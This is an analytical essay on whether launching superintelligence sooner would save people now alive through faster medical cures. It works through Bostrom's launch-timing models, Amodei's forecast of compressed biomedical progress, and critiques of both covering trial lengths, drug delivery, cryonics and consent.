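# How quickly medical advances from superintelligence would reach people alive today

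## The claim that faster AI would save people now alive

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. No such system is in use yet, and people who expect one disagree about how fast the world should move towards it. Some argue for moving fast because disease and aging cause most deaths and a superintelligence could find cures for both. On this argument, each year of delay means the deaths of everyone the cures would have saved that year.

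People who make this argument usually cite a figure of 170,000 deaths a day, or about 62 million a year. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, gives the daily figure as the toll of continuing without superintelligence. It is consistent with population statistics. *How many people die and how many are born each year?* (Ritchie and Mathieu, 2023), a page that carries current United Nations figures, puts deaths in 2025 at 63 million. Annual deaths are also rising as the world's population ages, and Statistics Times (2025), using UN projections, puts them at nearly 123 million in 2100. If the argument is sound, a year's delay will lead to more deaths later in the century than it does now.

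People who reason this way usually treat the launch, the moment at which superintelligence goes to work in the world, as a single date. Bostrom does so too, while granting that the real thing may be a gradual spread of better and better systems. Even with that simplification, the figure of 62 million lives a year holds only if four things are true:

1. The cures are possible. Biology has to allow them, and a superintelligence has to be able to find them.
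2. They come soon after launch. A treatment that arrives thirty years later does nothing for most of the people who are old when the launch happens.
3. They reach most people. If only rich countries can buy a cure, most of the 62 million die as before.
4. They would not have come as soon anyway. If ordinary medicine was going to produce the same treatment by the same date, the earlier launch saved nobody.

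For the argument to hold, people must also survive the launch. Some researchers think superintelligence could kill everyone, and the argument by itself leaves out the probability of this. Anyone who wants to use the argument to decide when to launch has to include that probability.

### What people die of

The World Health Organization (WHO) sorts deaths into three groups: communicable diseases, among which it counts maternal, newborn and nutritional conditions; noncommunicable diseases such as heart disease, cancer and dementia; and injuries. Noncommunicable diseases caused 74% of all deaths in 2023, up from 58% in 2000, according to a summary of WHO's latest estimates in the *Public health round-up*. That is about 45 million people a year. WHO's *The top 10 causes of death* (2026) has these seven at the head of the list, out of 61 million deaths in all:

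| Cause | Deaths in 2023 |
|---|---|
| Ischaemic heart disease (narrowed heart arteries) | 9.5 million |
| Stroke | 6.8 million |
| Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease | 3.6 million |
| Lower respiratory infections, such as pneumonia | 2.7 million |
| Alzheimer's disease and other dementias | 2.1 million |
| Diabetes | 2.0 million |
| Cancers of the windpipe and lungs | 1.8 million |

Together they make up nearly half of the total. Scimex's *Heart-related diseases caused 1-in-3 deaths globally in 2023* reports separate estimates that all diseases of the heart and blood vessels caused 19.2 million deaths, about one in three.

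These numbers are less certain than they look, because most countries do not record causes of death well and statisticians fill the gaps with models. Of the 61 million deaths in 2023, only about 12 million were recorded with meaningful information on the cause, according to WHO's *World Health Statistics 2026*. The broad picture is probably reliable, though the exact figure for any one disease in a poor country may not be.

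Most of the diseases in the table occur late in life, which makes the first premise harder to meet than it sounds. Someone of 85 who survives a heart attack thanks to a new drug still faces stroke, cancer and dementia, often within a few years. Curing one of these diseases would therefore save fewer years of life than one might expect from the number of people it kills. To prevent most of these deaths, medicine would have to cure many diseases at about the same time or treat the aging that makes people vulnerable to all of them.

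Age at death varies widely between regions. *Global burden of 292 causes of death in 204 countries and territories* (2025) puts the average age at death in 2023 at 63.4 years. The average was 80.9 for women and 74.8 for men in high-income countries, compared with 38.0 for women and 35.6 for men in sub-Saharan Africa. These are not life expectancies. A country with many children and few old people will have a low average age at death even if its adults live fairly long. *Global age-sex-specific all-cause mortality and life expectancy estimates for 204 countries* (Schumacher, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) counts 60.1 million deaths in all, 4.67 million of them among children under five.

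People in poor countries also die of different causes, often ones that doctors already know how to treat. According to WHO, seven of the ten leading causes of death in low-income countries were communicable in 2023, although communicable diseases as a group had just fallen below half of all deaths there for the first time. *Global burden of 292 causes of death in 204 countries and territories* estimates that tuberculosis, malaria and diarrhoeal diseases together killed about 2.8 million people that year. Antibiotics cure most tuberculosis, drugs cure most malaria, and a solution of sugar and salts keeps most patients with diarrhoea alive. These deaths are the clearest reason not to assume that a cure, once it exists, will reach most people.

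Medicine also improves without superintelligence. WHO reports that deaths from HIV and AIDS fell by 62% between 2000 and 2023. In high-income countries, deaths from ischaemic heart disease fell by 18% and from stroke by 26% over the same period, even as those populations grew older. The right comparison is therefore between a world with superintelligence and one in which death rates keep falling slowly. This makes the argument somewhat weaker, but it still holds, because total deaths are still rising and nothing in the past quarter-century of progress looks like a treatment for aging.

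### Why the argument counts only people now alive

Comparing the deaths a delay would cause with the risk of launching depends on a disputed moral assumption about whose lives count. On the person-affecting view, only effects on particular people count, in this case those now alive, and creating more people has no weight. On the impersonal view, people who might live in the future also count, whoever they turn out to be. Bostrom adopts the person-affecting view for the 2026 paper and leaves the impersonal view for later work.

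The answer depends mostly on whether future generations count. If they do, as on the impersonal view, human extinction would mean the loss of the 8.2 billion people now alive and everyone who would have come after them, perhaps for a very long time. Even a slight reduction in the probability of catastrophe would then outweigh 62 million deaths. Bostrom argued in 2003, as he notes in the newer paper, that on this view even very long delays to technology can be the best choice if they lower the risk to humanity's survival.

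The person-affecting view counts only people now alive. Extinction would kill all 8.2 billion of them, while 62 million, about three-quarters of one percent, would die during a year's delay. So, if all four premises hold, a year's delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by roughly three-quarters of a percentage point or more. This calculation is crude because it treats every death as an equal loss, but it shows why the person-affecting view gives the argument its force. The lives lost to a delay and the expected lives saved by it are close enough in number that the answer depends on facts about safety research and medicine. Bostrom compares the situation to that of a heart patient who will die without an operation and may die during it.

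The person-affecting view also lowers the number of deaths that count against a year's delay. If the launch is five or more years away, every child who dies under the age of five in the launch year is not yet born today, and strictly does not count. On current figures, these children make up about 8% of deaths, so a year's delay could lead to the deaths of somewhat fewer people now alive than the total number who will die that year. Someone who finds it absurd to leave the children out has a reason to doubt the person-affecting view, or at least the version that counts only people alive today. But including them weakens the argument for faster AI, because it is then hard to say why the generations that extinction would prevent should not count too.

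### From discovery to patient

Turning an idea for a cure into a treatment that patients receive takes many steps, most of which have little to do with coming up with ideas.

Drug development begins in the laboratory, where researchers identify something in the body they want to change, such as a protein that drives a tumor's growth, and look for a substance that changes it. They test the substance in cells and then in animals to see whether it works and whether it does harm. Most candidates fail at this stage or later.

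Human trials follow, normally in three phases. In phase 1, doctors give the treatment to a small group, often a few dozen healthy volunteers, mainly to learn what dose people can tolerate. In phase 2, they give it to patients, perhaps a few hundred, and look for the first signs that it helps. In phase 3, researchers randomly assign hundreds or thousands of patients to receive either the new treatment or a comparison, which may be the existing treatment or a dummy pill, so that the two groups don't differ in any other way that matters. To learn whether a drug prevents heart attacks, for example, they have to wait until enough people in the comparison group have had one. The length of the wait depends on the disease, the number of patients and how much better the treated patients do, and better analysis alone cannot eliminate it.

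If the results are good, the company sends them to a regulator, such as the Food and Drug Administration in the United States, which checks the evidence and decides whether to allow sales. The manufacturer has to produce the treatment in quantity and to a consistent standard, which is fairly easy for a simple pill and hard for a therapy made from living cells. An insurer, a health ministry, a charity or the patient has to pay for it. Clinics have to be able to diagnose the disease and have staff who can give the treatment, and patients have to be willing to take it.

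A new treatment typically takes ten to fifteen years to get from the laboratory to approval, and longer to reach most of the world's patients. The lag for any particular person is the time between the launch of superintelligence and when that person can get the treatment, so it can be short for someone in Boston and long for someone in rural Chad.

Bostrom argues that AI just short of superintelligence might make medical breakthroughs but is unlikely to reduce mortality greatly in a short time, because many innovations must go through extensive trials and then take time to spread across the world. Yet his paper's basic model has the death rate drop as soon as superintelligence is successfully launched. Perhaps a superintelligence could eliminate most of this delay, but that claim needs its own argument, because new treatments would depend on the same trials, factories and clinics just after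 the launch as just before it.

### How soon, and how much sooner

The lag between AI's launch and the arrival of cures is easy to confuse with the pass-through, which is the number of years sooner that treatments would arrive for each year sooner that AI launches. A forecast that AI will cure most diseases within ten years of its launch is about the lag, while the claim that each year of delay causes 62 million deaths is about the pass-through.

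Pass-through can be full even when the lag is long. Suppose that cures take ten years to reach patients whatever the launch date. Launching in 2039 rather than 2040 then brings the cures in 2049 rather than 2050. Patients gain the full year, so the pass-through is 1. The earlier launch saves people who would have died between 2049 and 2050, not those who die around the launch. So the fact that trials take a decade, which critics of the argument often cite, does not by itself reduce the number of lives at stake in a year's delay.

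A short lag is equally compatible with no pass-through. Suppose a treatment needs a kind of factory that will not be ready before 2041, however clever the designers are. Patients would wait one year after a 2040 launch and two years after a 2039 launch. The cure would arrive in 2041 either way, so the earlier launch would save nobody.

The arrival date of treatments is the launch date plus the lag, so the pass-through of launching one year earlier is 1 minus the years that the earlier launch adds to the lag. If an earlier launch lengthens the lag from 10 years to 10.6, treatments come 0.4 years sooner, and the 62 million falls to about 25 million even if every other premise holds. The lag will grow if some of the work needed to deliver treatments is already proceeding before the launch, at a pace that doesn't depend on the launch date. For example, governments may be reforming their drug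 laws, firms may be building plants, and researchers may be following thousands of volunteers as they age. If superintelligence arrives a year earlier, all of this work will be a year less advanced. Where no such work is under way, or where superintelligence would make it all unnecessary, the pass-through stays close to 1.

The lag still matters when the pass-through is 1, because the launch could cause a catastrophe that kills everyone. With a ten-year lag, more than 600 million people die between the launch and the arrival of the cures, whichever year the launch falls in. Most of them are alive on the day of the launch, so they face the full risk of catastrophe but never receive the medicine.

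## The case that superintelligence would save most people now alive

Bostrom has built several models for weighing the people who would die waiting for superintelligence against the people a failed launch would kill. He compares launching it to surgery on a heart patient, in reply to critics who liken rapid AI development to Russian roulette, a game that a sensible person can refuse to play. The patient is already in danger, because the small daily risk of dying from the disease adds up. Putting the operation off can still make sense if a more skillful surgeon may soon be available. Delay has a similar benefit in the models, because safety research lowers the probability of catastrophe over time.

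The comparison is less apt in one respect, because the patient has only months to live, whereas the average person alive today has decades. The models offset this difference with the very long life that Bostrom assumes a successful launch would bring.

### Launching now or never

The simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Bostrom puts average remaining life expectancy at 40 years without superintelligence and 1,400 years after a successful launch. The first figure is global life expectancy at birth, about 73, minus the median age of the world's population, a little over 30, rounded. The second is based on the death rate of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries, roughly 0.07% a year. If medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that level permanently, people would live 1/0.0007 years on average, or about 1,400.

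If the launch kills everyone with probability x, it gives each person an expected (1 − x) × 1,400 years, which is more than the 40 expected without it as long as x is below 97.1%. Even a launch with a 90% chance of killing everyone would give each person an expected 140 years.

The general condition uses the mortality hazard, the yearly rate at which people die. Write m₀ for the hazard before the launch and m₁ for the hazard after it, and q₀ and q₁ for the quality of life before and after. Launching raises expected (quality-adjusted) lifespan if

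x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

With hazards of 1/40 and 1/1,400 and no change in quality of life, this again gives a break-even of 97.1%. If life after the launch were twice as good, the break-even would be 98.6%.

The 97% figure comes almost entirely from the assumed life expectancy of 1,400 years. Replying to a reader on the forum LessWrong, where he also posted the paper, Bostrom wrote that he had picked the 1,400 figure somewhat arbitrarily, to show that life expectancy can rise even at quite high levels of AI risk. He told another reader that the model does not show a 97% risk to be acceptable. Bostrom also considers a life expectancy of 60 years after the launch, in case superintelligence for some reason leaves aging untreated. The break-even catastrophe probability then falls to 33%. At 100 years it would be 60%. The expected benefit therefore depends mostly on treating aging, and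 much less on curing diseases one at a time.

A break-even of 33% is still high, but the alternative in this model is never to launch, which few people propose. For most people, the disagreement is about when to launch. Bostrom notes that even Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who call for a global ban on advanced AI, seem to favor building superintelligence eventually.

### The best launch date

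In Bostrom's timing model, safety research continues while the launch waits. Let p₀ be the catastrophe probability of launching today, and suppose safety work removes a fraction g of the remaining risk each year. The probability at a launch t years from now is then p₀e^(−rt), where r = −ln(1 − g). With 5% yearly progress, a risk of 50% falls to 47.5% after one year and to about 45% after two. Meanwhile people die at the rate m₀. A person now alive can expect this many more years:

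E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) / m₁

The first term is the years before the launch. The second is the chance of living to see the launch, times the chance that it goes well, times the 1,400 years that follow. The launch date that makes E(t) largest is

t* = (1/r) × ln[ p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) ]

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best date is today.

With an initial risk of 50% and safety progress of 5% a year, r is 0.0513, m₀ is 0.025 and m₁ is 0.0007. The expression in brackets is 0.5 × 0.0763 / 0.0243, or 1.57. Its logarithm is 0.45, and dividing by r gives a best delay of 8.8 years. By then the probability of catastrophe has fallen to about 32%. A person now alive can expect 774 more years with this delay, compared with 700 with a launch today.

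In this example, launching at the best time still carries nearly a one-in-three chance of killing everyone. Another year of safety work would lower that risk by about 1.6 percentage points. But 2.5% of people would die during that year, and about two-thirds of them would have lived very long lives without the delay, so waiting would do more harm than good.

The exact launch date matters less than a figure like 8.8 years suggests. Any launch between today and about 21 years from now gives at least 90% of the maximum expected lifespan, because the deaths from waiting and the gains in safety nearly cancel over that range. If supporters of speed and supporters of caution both accepted this model and these numbers, they would have little to argue about as far as their own lifespans go.

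The best delays for other starting points vary widely:

| Yearly safety progress | 5% initial risk | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
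| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

These are Bostrom's figures, except for the 31.4 years, which he gives as 14.3. A reader who recalculated his table found the error, and the formula does give 31.4. The best wait is short when safety work is fast, because researchers soon finish most of it, and also when it is very slow, because waiting reduces the risk so little. A long wait is best only when the risk is high and safety progress is slow but still fast enough to justify waiting.

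Bostrom then varies the assumptions. With a 50% risk and 10% progress, the best delay rises from 9.4 years to 11.3 if people discount future years at 3% a year. Adding the assumption that life after the launch is twice as good lowers it to 6.7, and adding that people value each additional year less the more years they have raises it to 8.4. In further versions, safety work speeds up once a system capable of superintelligence exists, because researchers can then study that system, and slows down again as they run out of easy improvements. In many of these cases, the best plan is to reach that point quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before launching, which Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If researchers can also run informative safety tests, the best plan is to launch early if the system keeps passing and hold off if it keeps failing, rather than set a fixed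 date.

These estimates probably overstate the harm of waiting. A death rate of 2.5% a year would mean about 200 million deaths in the first year among the 8.2 billion people now alive, more than three times the real number. Bostrom chose that rate so that people would have 40 years left on average, and he holds it constant. Real death rates are low for most people and climb steeply in old age, so many fewer people would die in the early years of a delay. With the actual rate of about 0.76%, the best delay in the worked example is 28 years and the risk at launch is 12%. But 0.76% is too low for a long delay, because the people now alive will die at higher rates as they grow older. The best launch date therefore lies between the dates that the two rates give.

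A more modest medical success would have a similar effect. If life expectancy after the launch is 60 years and the rest of Bostrom's example is unchanged, the best delay is about 30 years and the risk at launch is about 11%. The case for launching within a decade therefore depends on treatments for aging that work extremely well.

### Where the lag disappears

The argument also assumes that people get those treatments immediately. In the formula for E(t), the death rate is m₀ until the launch and m₁ from then on. Everyone who survives the launch, including a 90-year-old with cancer, immediately has the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. The formula has no term for the delay between the launch and treatment. Bostrom's later models, with discounting, risk aversion and safety tests, all keep the same sudden drop in the death rate.

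He expects trials and slow scale-up to delay medical advances just before the launch, but his models include no such delay after it, and he doesn't explain the difference. He also treats the earlier delay as a reason to keep any pause short, because people can't expect much medical relief while they wait. Both assumptions, a delay before the launch and none after it, make an early launch look better, though how much better depends on how long the delay would be.

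The two periods may be different, and the best defense of the model is that superintelligence could get around delays that would stop anything weaker. Doctors run trials because nobody can reliably predict what a new substance will do in the human body. A system that understood the body well enough could predict this, and a trial would then only confirm the prediction. Whether this is possible depends on where the missing knowledge is. Some of it may lie unnoticed in existing data, where a superintelligence could find it in days. Some may require observing patients for months or years, which greater intelligence could not shorten. People would also have to trust the system's predictions soon after a launch that many of them had expected to kill them.

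Legal approval might not cause much delay either. If even one government allows a treatment, a dying patient has good reason to travel there and take an untested drug. This could bring the lag close to zero for people with money who are strong enough to fly. It would do little for most of the 170,000 people who die each day, and clinics there would still need the drug in large quantities.

### Preserving people until treatment exists

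Another way to deal with the lag is to preserve people who would otherwise die before the treatment reaches them. In cryonics, a team cools a person's body or brain soon after legal death, usually to the temperature of liquid nitrogen, with chemicals that limit the damage from ice. Supporters hope that later medicine can repair the damage, cure whatever killed the patient and revive them. Chemical fixation of the brain is an alternative. Nobody has yet revived a person preserved by either method. If either method did work, the people preserved could survive even a ten-year lag.

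On LessWrong, the user quetzal_rainbow used this idea to object to the paper. The user argued that if the probability of catastrophe is replaced with the probability that cryonics fails, Bostrom's reasoning becomes a good argument for cryonics, which also wouldn't risk everyone else's life. Bostrom agreed that progress in cryonics, or better still in medicine for aging, would make longer waits worthwhile. He thought there was a decent chance that existing methods already preserve people well enough and have done so for decades. But almost nobody signs up, and he suspected this was partly because cryonics would interrupt a person's social life.

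His answer points to a problem with using preservation to justify leaving out the lag. Preservation would make the wait for treatment less deadly, but it would do the same for a delay before launch. If doctors could preserve and later revive half of the people who die, the best delay in the worked example would rise from 8.8 years to about 25, and the risk at launch would be about 14%.

Brain preservation would favor launching superintelligence early only if preservation depended on superintelligence. It might, for instance because nothing less could make it reliable and cheap. Preservation also has an advantage over a new drug, since the patient is already legally dead and has little to lose if it fails. But it would still take time to reach people, because hospitals everywhere would have to learn to do it soon enough after each death to save the brain.

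### Would people now alive agree to it?

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls the apparent support for acceleration in Bostrom's paper abhorrent. He objects partly that Bostrom leaves out future generations and can then disown the conclusions as merely following from that assumption. His other objections apply even if only people now alive count.

One objection is that Bostrom measures what people would gain in years and well-being when he should ask what they want. Häggström imagines asking an average person what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 would be worth taking for the prospect of living to 1,000. He expects that most people would reject even 1%. He has no survey to support this guess, but it is plausible, and 1% is far below the 97% break-even risk in Bostrom's two-option model. To turn down a 1% risk for reasons of lifespan alone, a person would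 have to value 1,400 years only about 1% more than 40 years. Bostrom does allow for people valuing later centuries less than the next few decades, but with the rate of decline he takes from health economics, the break-even is still about 93%.

Some evidence suggests that the people closest to death want to go on living, so the objection that most people don't want to live that long may not apply to them. Tsevat, Dawson, Wu and colleagues (1998), whom Bostrom cites, asked hospital patients aged 80 and over how much of a remaining year they would give up in exchange for excellent health, and more than two-thirds would give up a month at most. Their reluctance to trade away time is also hardly a sign that they would be eager to gamble with it.

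The other explanation is that people care about more than their own lifespan. Jan Kulveit wrote on LessWrong that people want their children to have happy lives, the world not to end, and to live in a world they understand. Bostrom replied that concern for one's children is a reason to wait but concern for one's parents is a reason to hurry, and that AI could help people understand the world better than they do now. He said the wish that the world not end belonged in a separate analysis of how to minimize the risk of extinction, which he had put off.

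That last reply is the weakest. If a woman alive today wants humanity to outlast her, a failed launch would frustrate that wish, whether or not future people count in their own right. Even a mild preference like hers makes a large difference to the best launch date. Another LessWrong reader calculated the effect for an initial risk of 20% and safety progress of 10% a year. Without the preference, the best delay is 8 months, and people can expect to live about 1,120 more years. Someone willing to give up a tenth of those years for the sake of future generations would wait 11 years and could still expect about 1,000.

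Häggström also faults Bostrom for not mentioning consent. He concedes that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, but he thinks nobody should launch superintelligence without informed consent from a solid majority of the world's population. The omission stands out because Bostrom's argument uses a comparison to surgery, and surgeons don't operate on patients who refuse. When Kulveit raised a similar objection, Bostrom answered that the patient presumably makes the final decision but may still want someone to set out the risks and benefits first, and that one can do this for AI without settling who ought to decide. He added that the processes that determine the outcome will probably be neither morally ideal nor fully legitimate. This is a fair defense of doing the calculation, but people who object to the launch of superintelligence can't avoid its risks the way a patient can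 by refusing surgery.

The models also leave out some possible outcomes for survivors. In the basic version, everyone either dies at launch or lives a long and decent life. One reader argued that a third outcome was likely, in which a few powerful people control the AI and everyone else lives in permanent servitude. Bostrom's models cannot include a life worse than death because their quality weights are always positive. Bostrom notes that they also leave out the possibility that a failed launch would not kill everybody, which would make a higher probability of failure tolerable.

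Bostrom notes that his catastrophe probability can also stand for the share of humanity that a launch is expected to kill. A reader objected that, under the two-option model, a launch that was certain to kill 97% of people but let the other 3% live for 1,400 years would then be justified, which almost anyone would find horrible. Bostrom answered that the simple model ignores how gains and losses are distributed among people, and that there may be reasons to treat killing a random part of humanity differently from letting technology progress, even when the expected results are the same.

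The benefits can be just as uneven. Another reader imagined that only the world's roughly 3,000 billionaires received the treatment and lived for 1,400 years, which would raise the average life expectancy of everyone now alive by about four hours.

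## The case that a century of medicine could arrive in five to ten years

Bostrom's models leave out the time between a launch and the arrival of cures. Dario Amodei tried to estimate it in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). Amodei is a former biologist who runs Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. He predicted that AI would compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years.

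The five to ten years start when "powerful AI" arrives, his term for a system somewhat short of superintelligence. It would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and could work alone on a task for days or weeks. Millions of copies could run at once, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. They would have no bodies, but they could order materials, operate laboratory robots and tell human researchers which experiments to run.

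### What greater intelligence cannot speed up

Amodei rejects both the idea that such a system would transform the world in days and the idea that it would change little. For any task, he asks how much being smarter helps and what else the task needs.

Some steps in research happen at a fixed speed. Cells take time to grow, and researchers often can't plan one experiment until they have the result of the last. Sometimes the data don't exist. Particle physicists, for example, have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them. Some systems are so chaotic that even vastly more computing power would let people predict them only slightly further ahead. Legal requirements for trials and people's unwillingness to change their habits can also slow progress. Finally, the laws of physics limit what is possible.

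He thinks the main obstacles in biology are slow experiments, poor data and complexity, with human rules becoming important once trials begin. He expects intelligence to eventually find ways around every obstacle except physical law. It might, for instance, develop a cell test that replaces a long animal study.

*Levers for Biological Progress*, Niko McCarty's response to the essay, gives examples of these obstacles in ordinary laboratory work. Copying a piece of DNA and inserting it into cells, which almost every experiment in molecular biology requires, takes up to a week. The only way to be sure whether a plant gene will produce a working protein in the bacterium *E. coli* is to try it. When scientists deleted the gene for a major protein called Akt1 in mice, about 40% of the animals died as newborns and the rest seemed entirely normal. One London laboratory spent six months on a failing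 project before discovering that a chemical from a rubber gasket was spoiling the reaction.

McCarty doubts that even a superintelligence could reach its full potential in biology with today's data. This doesn't refute Amodei's argument, because the system he describes would run experiments and collect better data itself. But it suggests that the system would spend much of the first few years taking measurements, before many new drugs appeared.

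### Ten times faster, but not a hundred

The tenfold speed-up depends on Amodei's estimate that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of all progress in biology. His examples include CRISPR, which edits genes, and CAR-T therapy, in which doctors remove a patient's immune cells, alter them to attack the cancer and put them back. He thinks that with many more talented researchers, such discoveries could come at least ten times as often.

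He gives several reasons. The same few people often make more than one of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many came from small projects that nobody expected much of. Most of the discoveries don't depend on one another, so different teams could pursue them at once. Some could also have come much earlier. He writes that biologists knew about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR in the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a tool for editing genes.

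The CRISPR example is weaker than it sounds. Biologists first noticed the repeated DNA sequences in 1987, but no experiment showed that bacteria use them to fight viruses until 2007. Gene editing followed about five years later. A cleverer scientist might have guessed what the sequences did sooner, but most of the delay came before the 2007 experiment.

The tenfold figure also applies only to the major discoveries. If they account for half of progress and the other half continues at its present pace, biology as a whole would move 5.5 times as fast, and ten years would bring 55 years of progress. Reaching a full century in that time requires the other half to speed up as well. Amodei believes this other work mostly follows from the new tools, but it includes the slow process of turning a tool into a medicine.

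He doubts that a century of progress could happen in one year, because too many things would have to work the first time, including animal experiments and new laboratory equipment. He is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, since many projects can run side by side. But running more projects doesn't shorten any one of them, so on his view a lag of some years would remain however intelligent the system was.

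### Why a very good drug needs a shorter trial

Amodei argues that clinical trials are slow largely because the drugs are weak. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months and has significant side effects, so researchers need very large studies to judge it. If patients given a drug did much better than untreated ones, researchers would know sooner that it worked, and it could qualify for accelerated approval.

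The statistics support him up to a point. Suppose researchers give a new drug to half the patients in a trial and then count deaths. Let h be the death rate among treated patients divided by the rate among the others. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of deaths they need is about

31.4 / (ln h)²

For a trial with 2,000 patients, this gives the following waits:

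| The drug lowers the death rate by | Deaths needed | Wait if untreated patients die at 10% a year | Wait if they die at 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 630 | 4.2 years | 42 years |
| 50% | 65 | 5 months | 4.4 years |
| 80% | 12 | 5 weeks | 1 year |

These waits leave out the time needed to recruit patients, complete the earlier phases and get approval, and the formula is only approximate for the largest effects. Still, a trial of a drug that halves the death rate needs about a tenth as many deaths as a trial of one that lowers it by a fifth. For a disease that kills quickly, Amodei is right that better drugs would greatly shorten the wait.

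The last column shows a problem with the argument. Preventing a disease usually means treating people who are still well, few of whom would have become ill in any given year. His own example, the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19, worked extremely well, but the two main trials each enrolled at least 30,000 people because only a small share of volunteers would catch the disease within a few months.

A small trial also reveals little about rare harms. If none of 100 patients has a particular side effect, its true frequency could still be as high as 3%. Someone dying of cancer might accept that uncertainty, but a healthy 50-year-old considering a drug to prevent Alzheimer's disease probably wouldn't.

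Regulators approved the COVID vaccines in nine months, and Amodei thinks approval arguably should have taken about two. He assumes that each drug will take about a year from start to finish and that researchers will need only a few tries. Three tries would then take about three years, well within his forecast. In a later essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he puts the typical time at 7 to 8 years in both the United States and Europe and warns that without reform AI will "jam or overload" the system. At 7 to 8 years each, three tries in a row would take more than 20 years. Even a drug that worked the first time would have to enter trials within two or three years of powerful AI's arrival to meet the ten-year deadline.

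The one-year trial is the most important step in the argument for the forecast, and it depends on treatments having large effects. In *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, Ruxandra Teslo objects that a drug's chance of success and the speed of its trial are separate matters.

### Would most new treatments have large effects?

The forecast requires researchers to find at least one excellent treatment for each major disease within a few tries, but most new drugs don't have to work extremely well. Excellent treatments already exist for some diseases. CAR-T therapy has largely cured some types of leukemia, and GLP-1 drugs have made a large difference to obesity and diabetes.

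Amodei's father died of a disease whose cure rate rose sharply three or four years later, to about 95%, according to Rajiv Singh's *At Anthropic's $81 Billion Nasdaq Debut, Dario Amodei Spoke About His Father* (2026).

Large effects are most likely where a disease has a single known cause that a drug can remove, as with many infections and some inherited disorders. Most people who die each year have more complicated diseases. Cancer is many diseases, so a drug that works extremely well against one may do nothing for another, and tumors evolve to resist treatment. Researchers still don't agree on what causes Alzheimer's. AI might solve both problems, but drugs are usually weak because no one understands the disease well, and learning more takes some of the same slow experiments.

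### What the forecast includes

Amodei says that his list of expected cures follows no rigorous method and will almost certainly prove wrong in its details. He gives it to show how much progress he expects:

| Condition | What he expects | What might remain |
|---|---|---|
| Infectious disease | Reliable prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infections | Fast-evolving, drug-resistant strains |
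| Cancer | At least 95% fewer cases and deaths | Some rare, difficult cancers |
| Genetic disease | Prevention through embryo screening, and cures for most people who already have it | Disorders that affect a large share of the body's cells |
| Alzheimer's disease | Prevention, perhaps by fairly simple means | Damage that has already happened |
| Mental illness | Cures for most conditions | Conditions that arise from the structure of the brain |

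He also expects better treatments for heart disease, diabetes and most other illnesses, many of which he considers easier than cancer.

To support the cancer forecast, he notes that cancer death rates have fallen by about 2% a year for several decades, a pace he thinks would eliminate most cancer within the century even without AI. At that pace, death rates would fall by 64% in 50 years and 87% in 100, and a 95% reduction would take almost 150 years. So compressing a century of progress at the present rate isn't quite enough to reach the 95% reduction he forecasts, and AI would have to find something that human researchers were not on course to find.

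The boldest item is a doubling of the human lifespan to about 150 years. Amodei notes that life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century, from about 40 to 75. He concedes that most of that gain came from preventing early deaths, often in childhood, and that slowing aging would require different methods, but he relies on the long-term trend anyway. Some drugs have already extended the maximum lifespan of rats by 25% to 50%. He thinks the most important thing still missing may be a reliable measure of aging, so that researchers wouldn't have to wait for people to die. He adds in a footnote that people might not know within the 5 to 10 years whether lifespan had doubled.

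A lifespan of 150 is far short of the 1,400 years in Bostrom's example. To live 1,400 years, people would need what Amodei calls "escape velocity", where each round of treatments keeps them alive until better ones arrive. He says there is no guarantee that this is biologically possible.

The difference greatly affects the best launch date. If success gave people alive today an average of 120 more years, the break-even catastrophe probability in Bostrom's two-option model would fall from 97% to 67%. In the worked example of his timing model, the best delay would rise from 8.8 years to about 16, and the risk at launch would fall from 32% to about 22%. Amodei's forecast, though radical by medical standards, therefore gives much less reason to hurry than Bostrom's assumption.

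### How the forecast became a date

In the 2024 essay, Amodei made no firm prediction about when powerful AI would arrive, but he thought it could be as early as 2026. In early 2026, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had a roughly 50/50 hunch that it was one to three years away. Adding 5 to 10 years to that would put the cures between 2032 and 2039.

His later statements sound more definite. In September, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years. In November, as Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public, he told investors in a video that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past" in less than a decade. *Can AI cure cancer?* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the video and a more cautious letter from Anthropic's seven founders, which says that AI will "potentially"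 cure such diseases.

The video also makes a stronger claim than the 2024 essay, in which Amodei expected some cancers to persist and brain damage from Alzheimer's to be very hard to reverse. For a disease to become a relic, people everywhere must be able to get the treatment. Amodei told Patel that even COVID vaccines took a year and a half to reach everyone, and that he worries most about poorer countries.

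Many people in medicine rejected the date. Constantin reports that Karl Lauterbach, a former German health minister, called it impossible. Gary Marcus's hostile commentary, *Eli Lilly CEO becomes latest to push back* (2026), collects other reactions. Eric Topol, a medical researcher who describes himself as very optimistic about AI in health, also said it was impossible. Dave Ricks, who runs the drugmaker Eli Lilly, expected progress to be "steady and incremental" because much of biology is still unknown and randomized trials in people take a long time. Nicolas Kirchuk, the head of a cancer company, thought it more realistic that advanced cancer would become a chronic disease, as HIV has.

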